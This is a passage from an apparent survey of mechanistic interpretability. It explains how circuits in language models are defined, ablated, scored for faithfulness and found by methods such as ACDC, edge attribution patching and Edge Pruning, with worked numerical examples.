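These results weaken the case for learned features. The gap of 100 nodes to 1,500 neurons was partly due to the choice of neurons, so circuit size alone is no longer a good reason to train an SAE. Neurons also need no extra training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights takes about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The remaining argument for features is that people can understand them more easily. In Anthropic's tests, transcoder features scored well above neurons on interpretability, even after the researchers set weakly active neurons to zero. The 23 clear neurons show that some neurons are easy to interpret, but the researchers who selected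 them did so for that reason, and they concede that a fairly complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

The comparison between neurons and SAE features also depends on which SAEs are used. The Llama SAEs had only 8 features per activation dimension, compared with 64 in the study by Marks and colleagues, and better SAEs might produce smaller circuits. Another option is to change the model itself, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where training sets most of the weights to zero.

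### Three meanings of an edge

An edge can stand for a weight, for the signal that passes along it on a particular input, or for the measured effect of changing that signal. Edges stood for weights in Olah and colleagues' work on image models, and they stand for signals in attribution graphs. Conmy and colleagues searched for a circuit in GPT-2 by keeping or removing edges according to their effects.

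These can differ for the same pair of nodes. Suppose feature S feeds into feature T with a weight of 0.5. T also has other inputs, is active only if its total input is positive, and adds twice its activation to the logit of the right answer.

| Prompt | Weight | Activation of S | Signal from S to T | Other input to T | Activation of T | Drop in the logit if the signal is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
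| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weight is the same on all three prompts. The signal is the same on the first two, but it has no effect on prompt 2 because T would be inactive with or without it. On prompt 3 there is no signal to remove, but patching in the signal from prompt 1 would raise the logit by 4, so the measured effect also depends on the replacement value.

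Weights have the advantage of being the same for every input. Ge and colleagues point out that if one feature was the main cause of another's activation on one prompt, it should activate that feature again on the next, unless something new suppresses the second feature. But many weights between learned features never matter. In Anthropic's research model, some of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the largest positive weights, a considerable share joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

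Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But the resulting edges depend on a dataset, and the method misses cases where one feature always keeps another inactive, because the two are never active together.

Measured effects raise a different problem, because a change in one node can reach another by several routes. The study of neurons in Llama compared the direct effect of one neuron on another with the total effect, which includes routes through the neurons in between. Edges chosen by direct effect gave better circuits. The edges of the IOI circuit represent something between direct and total effects. Wang and colleagues froze all other heads when they measured the effect of one head on another, but they let the MLPs respond, so an edge between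 two heads can include routes through MLPs.

### Why a set of edges is not a set of paths

Suppose that A and E both send signals to B, which sends signals to C and D. A researcher believes that A matters for C and that E matters for D, so the important paths are A–B–C and E–B–D. To include both paths in a circuit, the researcher has to keep the edges A–B, B–C, E–B and B–D. But these edges also form the paths A–B–D and E–B–C, which the researcher believes do not matter.

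No choice of edges can keep the first two paths and exclude the others. Patching the edge from A to B would change what both C and D receive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by giving C and D separate copies of B, so that the two copies can receive different inputs.

In a small example, B passes on a pair of numbers, the first from A and the second from E. The pair is (1, 2) on the present prompt and (5, 7) on a contrasting one. C's copy of B takes A's signal from the present prompt and E's from the contrasting one, so C receives (1, 7). D's copy does the reverse, so D receives (5, 2).

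| Test | C receives | D receives | Output of D if it uses only the second number | Output of D if it adds both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four edges | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Keep only the two important paths | (1, 7) | (5, 2) | 2 | 7 |

If the researcher is right and D uses only the second number, D's output stays at 2. If D also uses the signal from A, its output changes from 3 to 7, so the researcher's account is wrong. Keeping all four edges cannot reveal the mistake because it leaves D's input unchanged.

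For a whole network, the method continues the copying back to the input until every path starts from its own copy of the prompt. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test whether the path through both layers matters, the researcher sets x₃ to the contrasting prompt and leaves the other three copies unchanged. If the output stays the same, the path does not matter for this pair of prompts.

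Researchers can use paths to state every claim they could state with edges, and more, but there are far too many paths to examine one by one. In an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer, which makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths from input to output. The same model has only 9,793 edges if each head has a single input. Researchers therefore test whole groups of paths at once, such as all those through a certain head, and use the same contrasting prompt for every path they consider unimportant.

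Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the two-head account of induction on 100,000 passages of web text. Their model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. A score of 0 per cent meant that the account did no better than one in which the induction heads don't matter, and 100 per cent meant that keeping only the chosen paths never changed the model's prediction error.

| Paths included | Share explained |
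|---|---|
| Direct paths to the induction heads' queries and values, and paths to their keys through the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Paths through all first-layer heads, but only from the token positions that should matter | 48.6% |
| The same, with the heads matching up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| The same, plus paths for repeating earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The simple account leaves out most of what these heads do on ordinary text. The last row includes the second behaviour of the head described at the start of this section. The researchers found that behaviour by looking for words on which the restricted model did worse than the original, such as the start of a name that had already appeared.

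### A separate node for each token position

The second row of that table depends on where in the text a signal comes from. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, so they carry a second copy of the current token to the induction heads. The simple account left out this copy. Adding the first-layer heads as whole nodes would have included it, but also everything they gather from other positions. The researchers instead added only the paths that begin at the current token, by running the heads on a prompt whose last token came from the real text and whose other tokens came from a different text. For the induction heads' queries, this raised the share explained from 48.7 to 72.6 per cent.

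If nodes are not separated by position, each head's node covers its activity at every token in the text. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads matter at the second "John", but a circuit with one node per head would also include their activity at "store" and "drink". With a separate node for each position, a researcher can ablate a head at "store" and keep it at the second "John". The head's edges then also show which position the information came from and where it went.

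The drawback is that a node such as "head 5.5 at the tenth token" has the same role in different sentences only if the sentences have the same structure. When all prompts follow one template, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect separately at each position. For other text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions in each prompt, then average over the prompts. Effects can cancel in this sum. A feature that raises the score by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another would have a total effect of zero, so the circuit would omit it.

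An attribution graph avoids the problem because it covers a single prompt, with no other sentences to match. The neuron circuits in Llama also have separate nodes for each position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. The roughly 200 nodes in those circuits may therefore represent fewer than 200 different neurons.

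## What is done to everything outside the circuit

The nodes in a circuit receive most of their input from nodes outside it. To run or score the circuit, researchers have to replace those inputs with other values. The same subgraph can be faithful with one set of replacement values and unfaithful with another, so the choice of values is part of the definition of a circuit.

### What each replacement leaves in

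In an invented example, an attention head sends 9 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 1 when it is singular. The next component subtracts 5, giving an output of 4 or −4. A positive output favours "are" over "is". Half the prompts have plural subjects. The last column of the table gives the squared difference from the normal output, averaged over both kinds of prompt.

| Replacement for the head's signal | Value on a plural prompt | Output on a plural prompt (normally 4) | Average squared error |
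|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 41 |
| Mean over the prompts | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Value from a random prompt | 9 or 1 | 4 or −4 | 32 |
| Value from a contrasting prompt | 1 | −4 | 64 |

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any signal that is the same on every prompt. The usual objection is that zero is arbitrary. The head in the example never sends 0, and replacing its signal with 0 favours "is" more strongly than a real singular subject does. In a trained model, zeros can produce later activations unlike any in training. Adding random noise to the input, another common method, can do the same.

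Mean ablation removes what varies between prompts and keeps what they have in common. In the indirect object task, for example, the next word is always a name, and the average activations preserve this information. The objection to mean ablation is that the result depends on which prompts are averaged.

Resample ablation patches in activations from another prompt, so each replacement is a value that the model really produces. The other prompt may be drawn at random from the dataset or written as a contrast to the original. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson point out that a contrasting prompt usually shares all but a few tokens with the original. Its activations can therefore still carry useful information about the original prompt. Researchers also have to design these pairs separately for each task, and some behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt.

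A more general objection to resampling is that it inserts false information. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or something it has never encountered. In the example, deletion accounts for an error of 16, because a fixed value gives the next component no information about whether the subject is plural. Spoofing adds 25 when the replacement is zero and 16 when it comes from a random prompt.

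### Optimal ablation

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output when the component has the fixed value a, and L measures the difference between the two. E is the average over the task's prompts. The researchers start with a at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

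In theory, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resampling from random prompts amounts to trying many constants, and the average of their errors cannot be lower than the smallest error.

In the example above, the best constant is the mean because the next component is linear, but in GPT-2 small they differ a lot. For the median head or MLP on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as random resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore seems to come from spoofing.

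The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits look good. When Li and Janson searched for the best circuits with 1,000 edges under each method, the error under optimal ablation was 32 per cent lower than with contrasting prompts, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with random prompts. Under the older methods, a search could also find circuits with fewer edges and about 85 per cent less error than the hand-made circuit of Wang and colleagues. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29 per cent less error. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since the hand-made circuit came from a careful study of the model. But that circuit has known gaps, so a method is not necessarily better because the circuit scores well under it.

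Another concern is that researchers train the constants on the task itself. A constant can't indicate whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but it can supply anything that helps on every prompt, such as a bias towards names. The best constants also depend on which edges the circuit contains, so a search that tests one edge at a time would have to retrain them at every step, which is too slow in practice.

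### A score between nothing and everything

Researchers often express faithfulness as a share of the full model's performance. The normalised score is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the metric, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. This is the scale from 0 to 1 that Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits.

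The empty circuit's performance depends on the ablation. With mean ablation, little information about the right answer remains, so the logit difference is usually close to zero. If all the replacements come from a contrasting prompt, the model in effect runs on that prompt and may strongly favour the wrong answer. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, while the empty circuit gets 0.5 with mean ablation and −3.8 with a contrasting prompt.

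| Replacement | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Contrasting prompt | 4 | 3 | −3.8 | 87% |
| Contrasting prompt, with a weaker circuit | 4 | 2 | −3.8 | 74% |

The first two rows show the same circuit with the same performance, and only the baseline differs. In practice, the circuit's own score changes too, because its nodes receive different signals from outside. In the last row, the contrasting prompt also lowers the circuit's score to 2. The changes in the baseline and the circuit's score partly cancel, so normalised scores can be close even when behaviour differs greatly.

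The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. For another kind, a circuit in a Gemma model scored only 0.07. Lowering the cut-off to admit more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily. A score well above 1 means that the missing parts normally suppress the behaviour, so it is a sign that the circuit is incomplete, not that it is very good.

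### One circuit, many scores

How much these choices matter for a real circuit was the subject of a study by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They identified six choices in any ablation test:

- the level of detail of the graph
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
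- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Researchers usually run the normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. Some instead run a contrasting prompt, restore the circuit's nodes to their values from the normal prompt, and check whether the right answer returns. But the restored nodes send their signals to every later node, including those outside the circuit, so the normal signal can travel along edges that aren't part of the circuit.

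Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They used the same measure, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no correction for the empty circuit. They ablated either nodes or edges, replaced activations with either means or values from individual three-name sentences, and treated token positions either separately or together. Some combinations gave scores below 0 per cent and others above 100 per cent.

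Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. The version closest to the original account of the circuit, which ablates edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, a less reassuring result than some other versions gave.

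Scores also rose as Miller and colleagues used more sentences to compute each mean. In their blog post on the study, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they write that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the figure of 87 per cent. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still favours particular wrong names, and that a larger sample removes this bias. The original score may therefore have been too low for a reason unrelated to the circuit.

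The averaged scores also varied widely between prompts. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names almost the same probability, because the ratio then has a very small denominator.

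A circuit's score can depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the score is 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores than dividing first would have. Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst cases, because a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can still match the model on average.

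### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation, and support this with a model whose algorithm they knew in advance. The model came from Tracr, a program that turns simple code into the weights of a small transformer. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Positions are the same for every text, so resampling leaves this information unchanged and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so under that method the circuit has to include the edge.

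This difference affected an earlier comparison of three search methods. Conmy and colleagues took the edges required under zero ablation as the correct circuit, but the methods they tested searched by resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Two of the methods also ablated nodes instead of edges. When Miller and colleagues adapted those two to work on edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

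Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. The same applies to the indirect-object task. With means over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between names, because the means already indicate that a name comes next. With zeros, the circuit also has to work out that a name comes next. A reader of the blog post commented that means over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros for this purpose, and the researchers agreed. A description of a mean-ablation test therefore needs to include the dataset used to compute the means.

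Some choices about ablation follow from the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a set of edges, and ablating at specific token positions to test a circuit defined at those positions. For the other choices, researchers have to decide what the task is and describe the test precisely.

Later studies have not settled on a convention. In 2026, for example, the study of neuron circuits in Llama replaced activations outside the circuit with their means, while Chen and colleagues replaced them with zeros. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same task and model.

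### Circuits that work alone

Under mean or resample ablation, a circuit can depend on background signals from the parts of the model it excludes. In the Tracr model, for example, the circuit without the position edge is perfectly faithful under resample ablation but cannot do the task if that edge is set to zero.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argued that a circuit should have to perform its task without such help. In a later version of the work, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), they introduced the term "sheaf", in its everyday sense of a bundle, for a part of the model that can do this. Their sheaves consist of both edges and individual weights, and they set everything else to zero. Chen and colleagues apply the same test to sets of edges alone.

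To find a sheaf, their program, DiscoGP, trains a mask over a model's edges and weights without changing the weights that remain. Training favors a small sheaf that gives the model's answer and whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance. The last condition is a different version of completeness from that of Wang and colleagues, who ablated the same nodes in the circuit and the full model and compared the results.

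The 2025 study compared DiscoGP with other methods on GPT-2 small and replaced everything each method left out of its circuit with zeros. One task was to choose the indirect object. Another was to complete facts such as "The capital city of Canada is", using only prompts the full model answered correctly.

| Method | Edges kept, indirect objects | Accuracy, indirect objects | Edges kept, facts | Accuracy, facts |
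|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy's program, which patches one edge at a time | 2.45% | 51.6% | 5.35% | 1.0% |
| Gradient estimates of each edge's effect | 3.48% | 58.3% | 5.92% | 0.9% |
| A trained mask over edges | 2.97% | 100% | 2.97% | 90.4% |
| DiscoGP, with a mask over edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 2.91% | 93.1% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the first task and close to 0 per cent on the second, so the circuits in the first two rows barely work by themselves. Their edges can still be important. The methods used to find them look for edges whose replacement changes the answer, so they miss any edge that carries the same necessary signal on every prompt. DiscoGP, by contrast, optimises for this exact test during training.

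Yu and colleagues also measured how much patching changes the signals on the edges. On the indirect-object task, the cosine similarity between the normal signals and their replacements was 0.943 when the replacements were means and 0.996 when they came from contrasting prompts. It was 0.597 when they came from an unrelated sentence. Yu and colleagues conclude that patching leaves much of the task's information in place.

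The figures show that the replacement preserves most of the signal, but not that it preserves the part that identifies the answer. Suppose the normal signal is (10, 1), its replacement is (10, −1), and only the second number indicates which name is right. The cosine similarity is 0.98 even though the replacement reverses the answer. The replacement preserves the constant 10, which could still matter to a circuit that needs it as background.

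The stricter test excludes any circuit that needs such background, so sheaves tend to contain parts that circuits under other definitions can omit. In the 2024 study, the sheaf for indirect objects included every MLP layer and more heads in the early layers than the circuit from Conmy's program. Wang and colleagues had left the MLPs running. A sheaf therefore includes more of what the model needs for the task, including general processing that isn't specific to choosing between names.

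An advantage of sheaves is that researchers can combine them. Yu and colleagues merged pairs of sheaves for different kinds of grammatical agreement by keeping every edge and weight in either sheaf. The merged sheaves were between 80 and 100 per cent accurate on each task, although the original sheaves had been trained separately.

Researchers still disagree about whether to set activations outside the circuit to zero. Yu and colleagues reject the objection that zeros take the model too far from its normal activations, because they consider complete removal the most rigorous test. They suggest that Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros because their circuit was incomplete. That may be part of the reason, but a circuit could also fail because zeros disrupt components that would work normally with realistic input.

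Success with zeros can also be misleading. A trained mask may find edges that happen to work together when everything else is set to zero, even if the full model relies on a different combination. Chen and colleagues found several sheaves with little overlap for the same task, which makes this a serious possibility. A sheaf with 100 per cent accuracy always ranks "Mary" above "John", but its logit difference could still be far from the model's, and it would then not be faithful by Wang and colleagues' criterion.

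### Proofs over a range of values

All these tests use a limited number of inputs and replacement values. Suppose a model computes 2x + max(0, 10(x − 1.05)) and a proposed circuit computes only 2x. The two agree at x = 0.9, 1 and 1.05, so a researcher who tested only those points would miss the difference of 0.5 at x = 1.1.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan look for circuits that provably match the model over a whole range. They offer two guarantees. The first covers a range of inputs. For every input z in a region Z around some reference inputs, the circuit's output must satisfy

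‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_C is the circuit, f_G is the full model, α is a fixed replacement for everything outside the circuit, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The other guarantee keeps the reference inputs fixed and varies α. The inequality must then hold for all replacement values that the model itself can produce outside the circuit on inputs from a chosen region.

To prove either guarantee, the researchers join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates reliable limits on a network's output over a whole region instead of testing individual points. If the difference stays below δ within these limits, the guarantee holds. The search starts with the full model and removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it.

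They tested this on four small image networks, using groups of three images. For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary tests on individual values and checked how many of the resulting circuits remained valid over the whole range. The input test set everything outside the circuit to zero.

| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that held for all inputs | Average size with proof for inputs | Ordinary circuits that held for all replacements (zero / mean) | Average size with proof for replacements |
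|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 | 58.0% / 55.7% | 17.0 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 | 46.4% / 33.3% | 65.6 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 | 38.0% / 40.5% | 34.3 |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 | 57.1% / 63.3% | 5.4 |

All the circuits from the new method held over the full range because the search required a proof at every step. Many ordinary circuits that had passed with zeros or means as replacements failed with other values that the model could produce. The proven circuits were usually about as large as the ordinary ones, but both could be large. For photographs, for example, the circuits with a guarantee for replacements kept 65.6 of 72 filters on average.

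The search with proofs was also much slower, taking between 3 and 90 minutes, while an ordinary search took less than a second on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models. They did not test any language models, and the input guarantee would be harder to interpret for text, because a slightly altered image is still an image, while most points near a token's vector do not correspond to any token.

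The guarantee for replacement values is more relevant to circuits in transformers, because with it researchers would no longer have to choose one value and hope that others give the same result. They would still have to decide which inputs may supply the replacements, and a circuit that holds for all values from three-name sentences could fail with values from ordinary web text.

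## How small a circuit is and how it is found

Most definitions do not specify how sparse a circuit must be, and Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion sets no limit on the number of nodes either. In practice, the search procedure determines the circuit's size.

Most procedures try to solve the same problem, which Bhaskar and colleagues write as

minimise E[D(p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃))] over all circuits C, subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c.

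G is the set of edges in the full graph, and C is the set in the circuit. p_G is the probability the model gives to the next token y after the prompt x. p_C is the probability the circuit gives to y when every edge outside the circuit carries the signal it has on a contrasting prompt x̃. E is the average over prompts, and c is the share of edges the circuit must leave out.

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_G ln(p_G/p_C), which is zero when the circuit and the model give every token the same probability. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09.

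The researcher has to choose c, because the formula does not determine it. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a c of 0.99 permits 324 edges and a c of 0.999 permits 32. Researchers also cannot try every subgraph, because the number of possible sets of edges has 9,781 digits. They use shortcuts instead, and each can miss different edges.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search program by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges in turn. It replaces the edge's signal with the one from the contrasting prompt and measures how much this increases the output's divergence from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, the program removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the edge.

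The threshold therefore determines the circuit's size. ACDC's circuit for completing a date with a later year had 68 of about 32,000 edges, but it could have had fewer with a higher threshold or more with a lower one. Other researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand, which suggests that few are unnecessary, but the circuit could still leave out something important. The threshold also applies to each edge separately, so small losses can add up. If 30,000 removals each increased the divergence by 0.0001, the total increase would be 3, which is very large.

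ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference to search for the indirect object circuit, ACDC did not find the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. ACDC also normally tests later layers and higher-numbered heads first, and in one experiment a different order changed the result.

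The search is also slow, since every edge requires a separate run of the model. For the 3.88 million edges of CodeLlama-13B, this would be impractical.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with an estimate from gradients, much as Marks and colleagues did for feature nodes. The estimated effect of patching the edge from component j to component i is

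(ỹⱼ − yⱼ) · ∂m/∂hᵢ,

where yⱼ and ỹⱼ are the outputs of j on the normal and contrasting prompts, hᵢ is the input to i, and m is the metric. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, the whole graph again takes only three passes through the model.

The result is a ranking of edges, so the researcher still has to decide how many to keep. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, used a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reached a chosen score.

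Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better and much faster than ACDC. This surprised them, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does. They recommend running EAP first, then using ACDC to refine the smaller graph.

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a signal. Suppose edges A and B each carry 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the receiving component outputs their sum, capped at 1. On the normal prompt the sum is 2, so slightly reducing either signal doesn't change the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, and EAP gives both edges a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0.

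Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem with a version called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points, as Marks and colleagues did. In the example, A and B fall together from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the fall, while their sum is above 1, and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so each edge has an estimated effect of −0.5 and both can stay in the circuit.

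Both versions of EAP score each edge without considering which others the circuit will contain, which is one of Bhaskar and colleagues' main objections to the method. The highest-ranked edges can therefore include two that duplicate each other, when one would have been enough, or lack an edge that the others need.

### Training a mask

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the edges together. It gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1, so that component i receives the input

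Σⱼ (zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ).

The edge carries its normal signal when z is 1, the contrasting signal when z is 0, and a mixture of the two when z is in between. For example, if the normal signal is 4, the contrasting signal is −4 and z is 0.75, the edge carries 3 − 1 = 2. Gradient descent adjusts the values of z to reduce the KL divergence, while a penalty pushes more of them towards 0. The model's weights do not change. The program then keeps the edges whose z is above a cut-off, such as 0.5.

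Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges on indirect object prompts from 30 templates. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that evaluated logical expressions as well as the full model, with roughly 1,550 edges, or about 0.04 per cent of the total.

The size of these circuits still depends on a training setting, the penalty's target for the share of edges to remove. Training usually removes slightly fewer edges than the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 100 per cent, which no circuit can reach, to push the search towards smaller circuits.

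Learning a mask can also produce a circuit that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues tested an older method that learns masks over components instead of edges. It had some success even on a "reset" network that had lost what it learned in training, especially when ablated components were set to zero. They concluded that the method was somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist. They did not test Edge Pruning, which came later, but the same concern applies to any method that optimises a mask directly for the score.

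### When either of two parts is enough

Even a careful search can leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose components A and B both send signals to a third component, which needs at least one of them to work (an OR gate). A search that removes one component at a time will leave out either A or B, depending on which it tries first.

| Order of tests | First test | Second test | Resulting circuit |
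|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | B is enough without A, so A goes | Nothing works without B, so B stays | B |
| B, then A | A is enough without B, so B goes | Nothing works without A, so A stays | A |

In the first order, B looks essential only because A has already been removed. Both circuits are faithful and neither could be smaller, but neither is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because each lacks the model's backup. The smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour can therefore leave out much of what the model would use if part of that circuit failed.

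*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares how different tests handle OR gates, AND gates (which need every input) and adders (where each input contributes separately). Most searches patch signals from a contrasting run into the normal run, while the reverse test restores normal signals in the contrasting run.

| Gate | Patching one edge in the normal run | Restoring one edge in the contrasting run |
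|---|---|---|
| OR | No change, because the other edge is enough | The answer returns |
| AND | The answer disappears | No change, because the other edge is still missing |
| Adder | The answer weakens | The answer partly returns |

Each test misses one kind of gate, so Chen and colleagues combined them. An edge that matters only in the normal run belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only in the contrasting run belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both belongs to an adder. The classification works best when the two searches keep about the same number of edges. If one search keeps many more, its extra edges may include adder edges that look like they belong to another kind of gate.

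Chen and colleagues applied this idea to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits captured more of what the model uses. Combined circuits also varied less when each search was run with 30 random seeds. On the indirect object task with 5,000 edges, pairs of ordinary circuits differed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits did, by about 510 edges for Edge Pruning, 127 for ACDC and 14.5 for EAP. This fits the explanation that ordinary searches choose arbitrarily between interchangeable edges.

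In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same role, while the AND gates tended to join components with different roles. The backup name movers are a familiar example of components that share a role. Signals in real models are rarely all or nothing, so the three gates describe them only approximately. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The combined circuits are mainly useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model could fall back on.

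### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Removing unnecessary parts one at a time does not guarantee the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose an answer requires three components. The first needs a signal from A or B, the second from A or C, and the third from A or D. A alone can supply all three. But a search that tests A first will remove it, because B, C and D can supply the signals instead. B, C and D then each become essential, so the search keeps all three instead of just A.

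Finding the smallest circuit in a network like this means choosing the fewest senders that include at least one from every group. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so every known algorithm that solves all cases can take impractically long on large ones. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit in any network is at least as hard, because a method that always did so could also solve every hitting set problem.

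*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in networks made only of feed-forward layers, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer would do. These results concern the worst case, and a trained language model may be easier to search than a network designed to be difficult. Even so, researchers have no general guarantee that a circuit found by ACDC, EAP or Edge Pruning is the smallest available.

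### Comparing methods across sizes

Because there is no correct circuit size, a fair comparison of search methods has to cover many sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Its four tasks are choosing indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

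Each method produces circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the graph. To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark converts them into edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as a proportional share of them. For example, if a node has 768 entries and 100 outgoing edges, 192 of its entries count as 25 edges.

The benchmark tests every circuit by patching from contrasting prompts. Let f(Cₖ) be the normalised faithfulness score (1 for the full model) of a circuit with a share k of the edges. The two measures are

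CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the model's own performance, so 0 is best. A circuit with a score of 1.5 raises the CPR because it does better than the model, but it also worsens the CMD.

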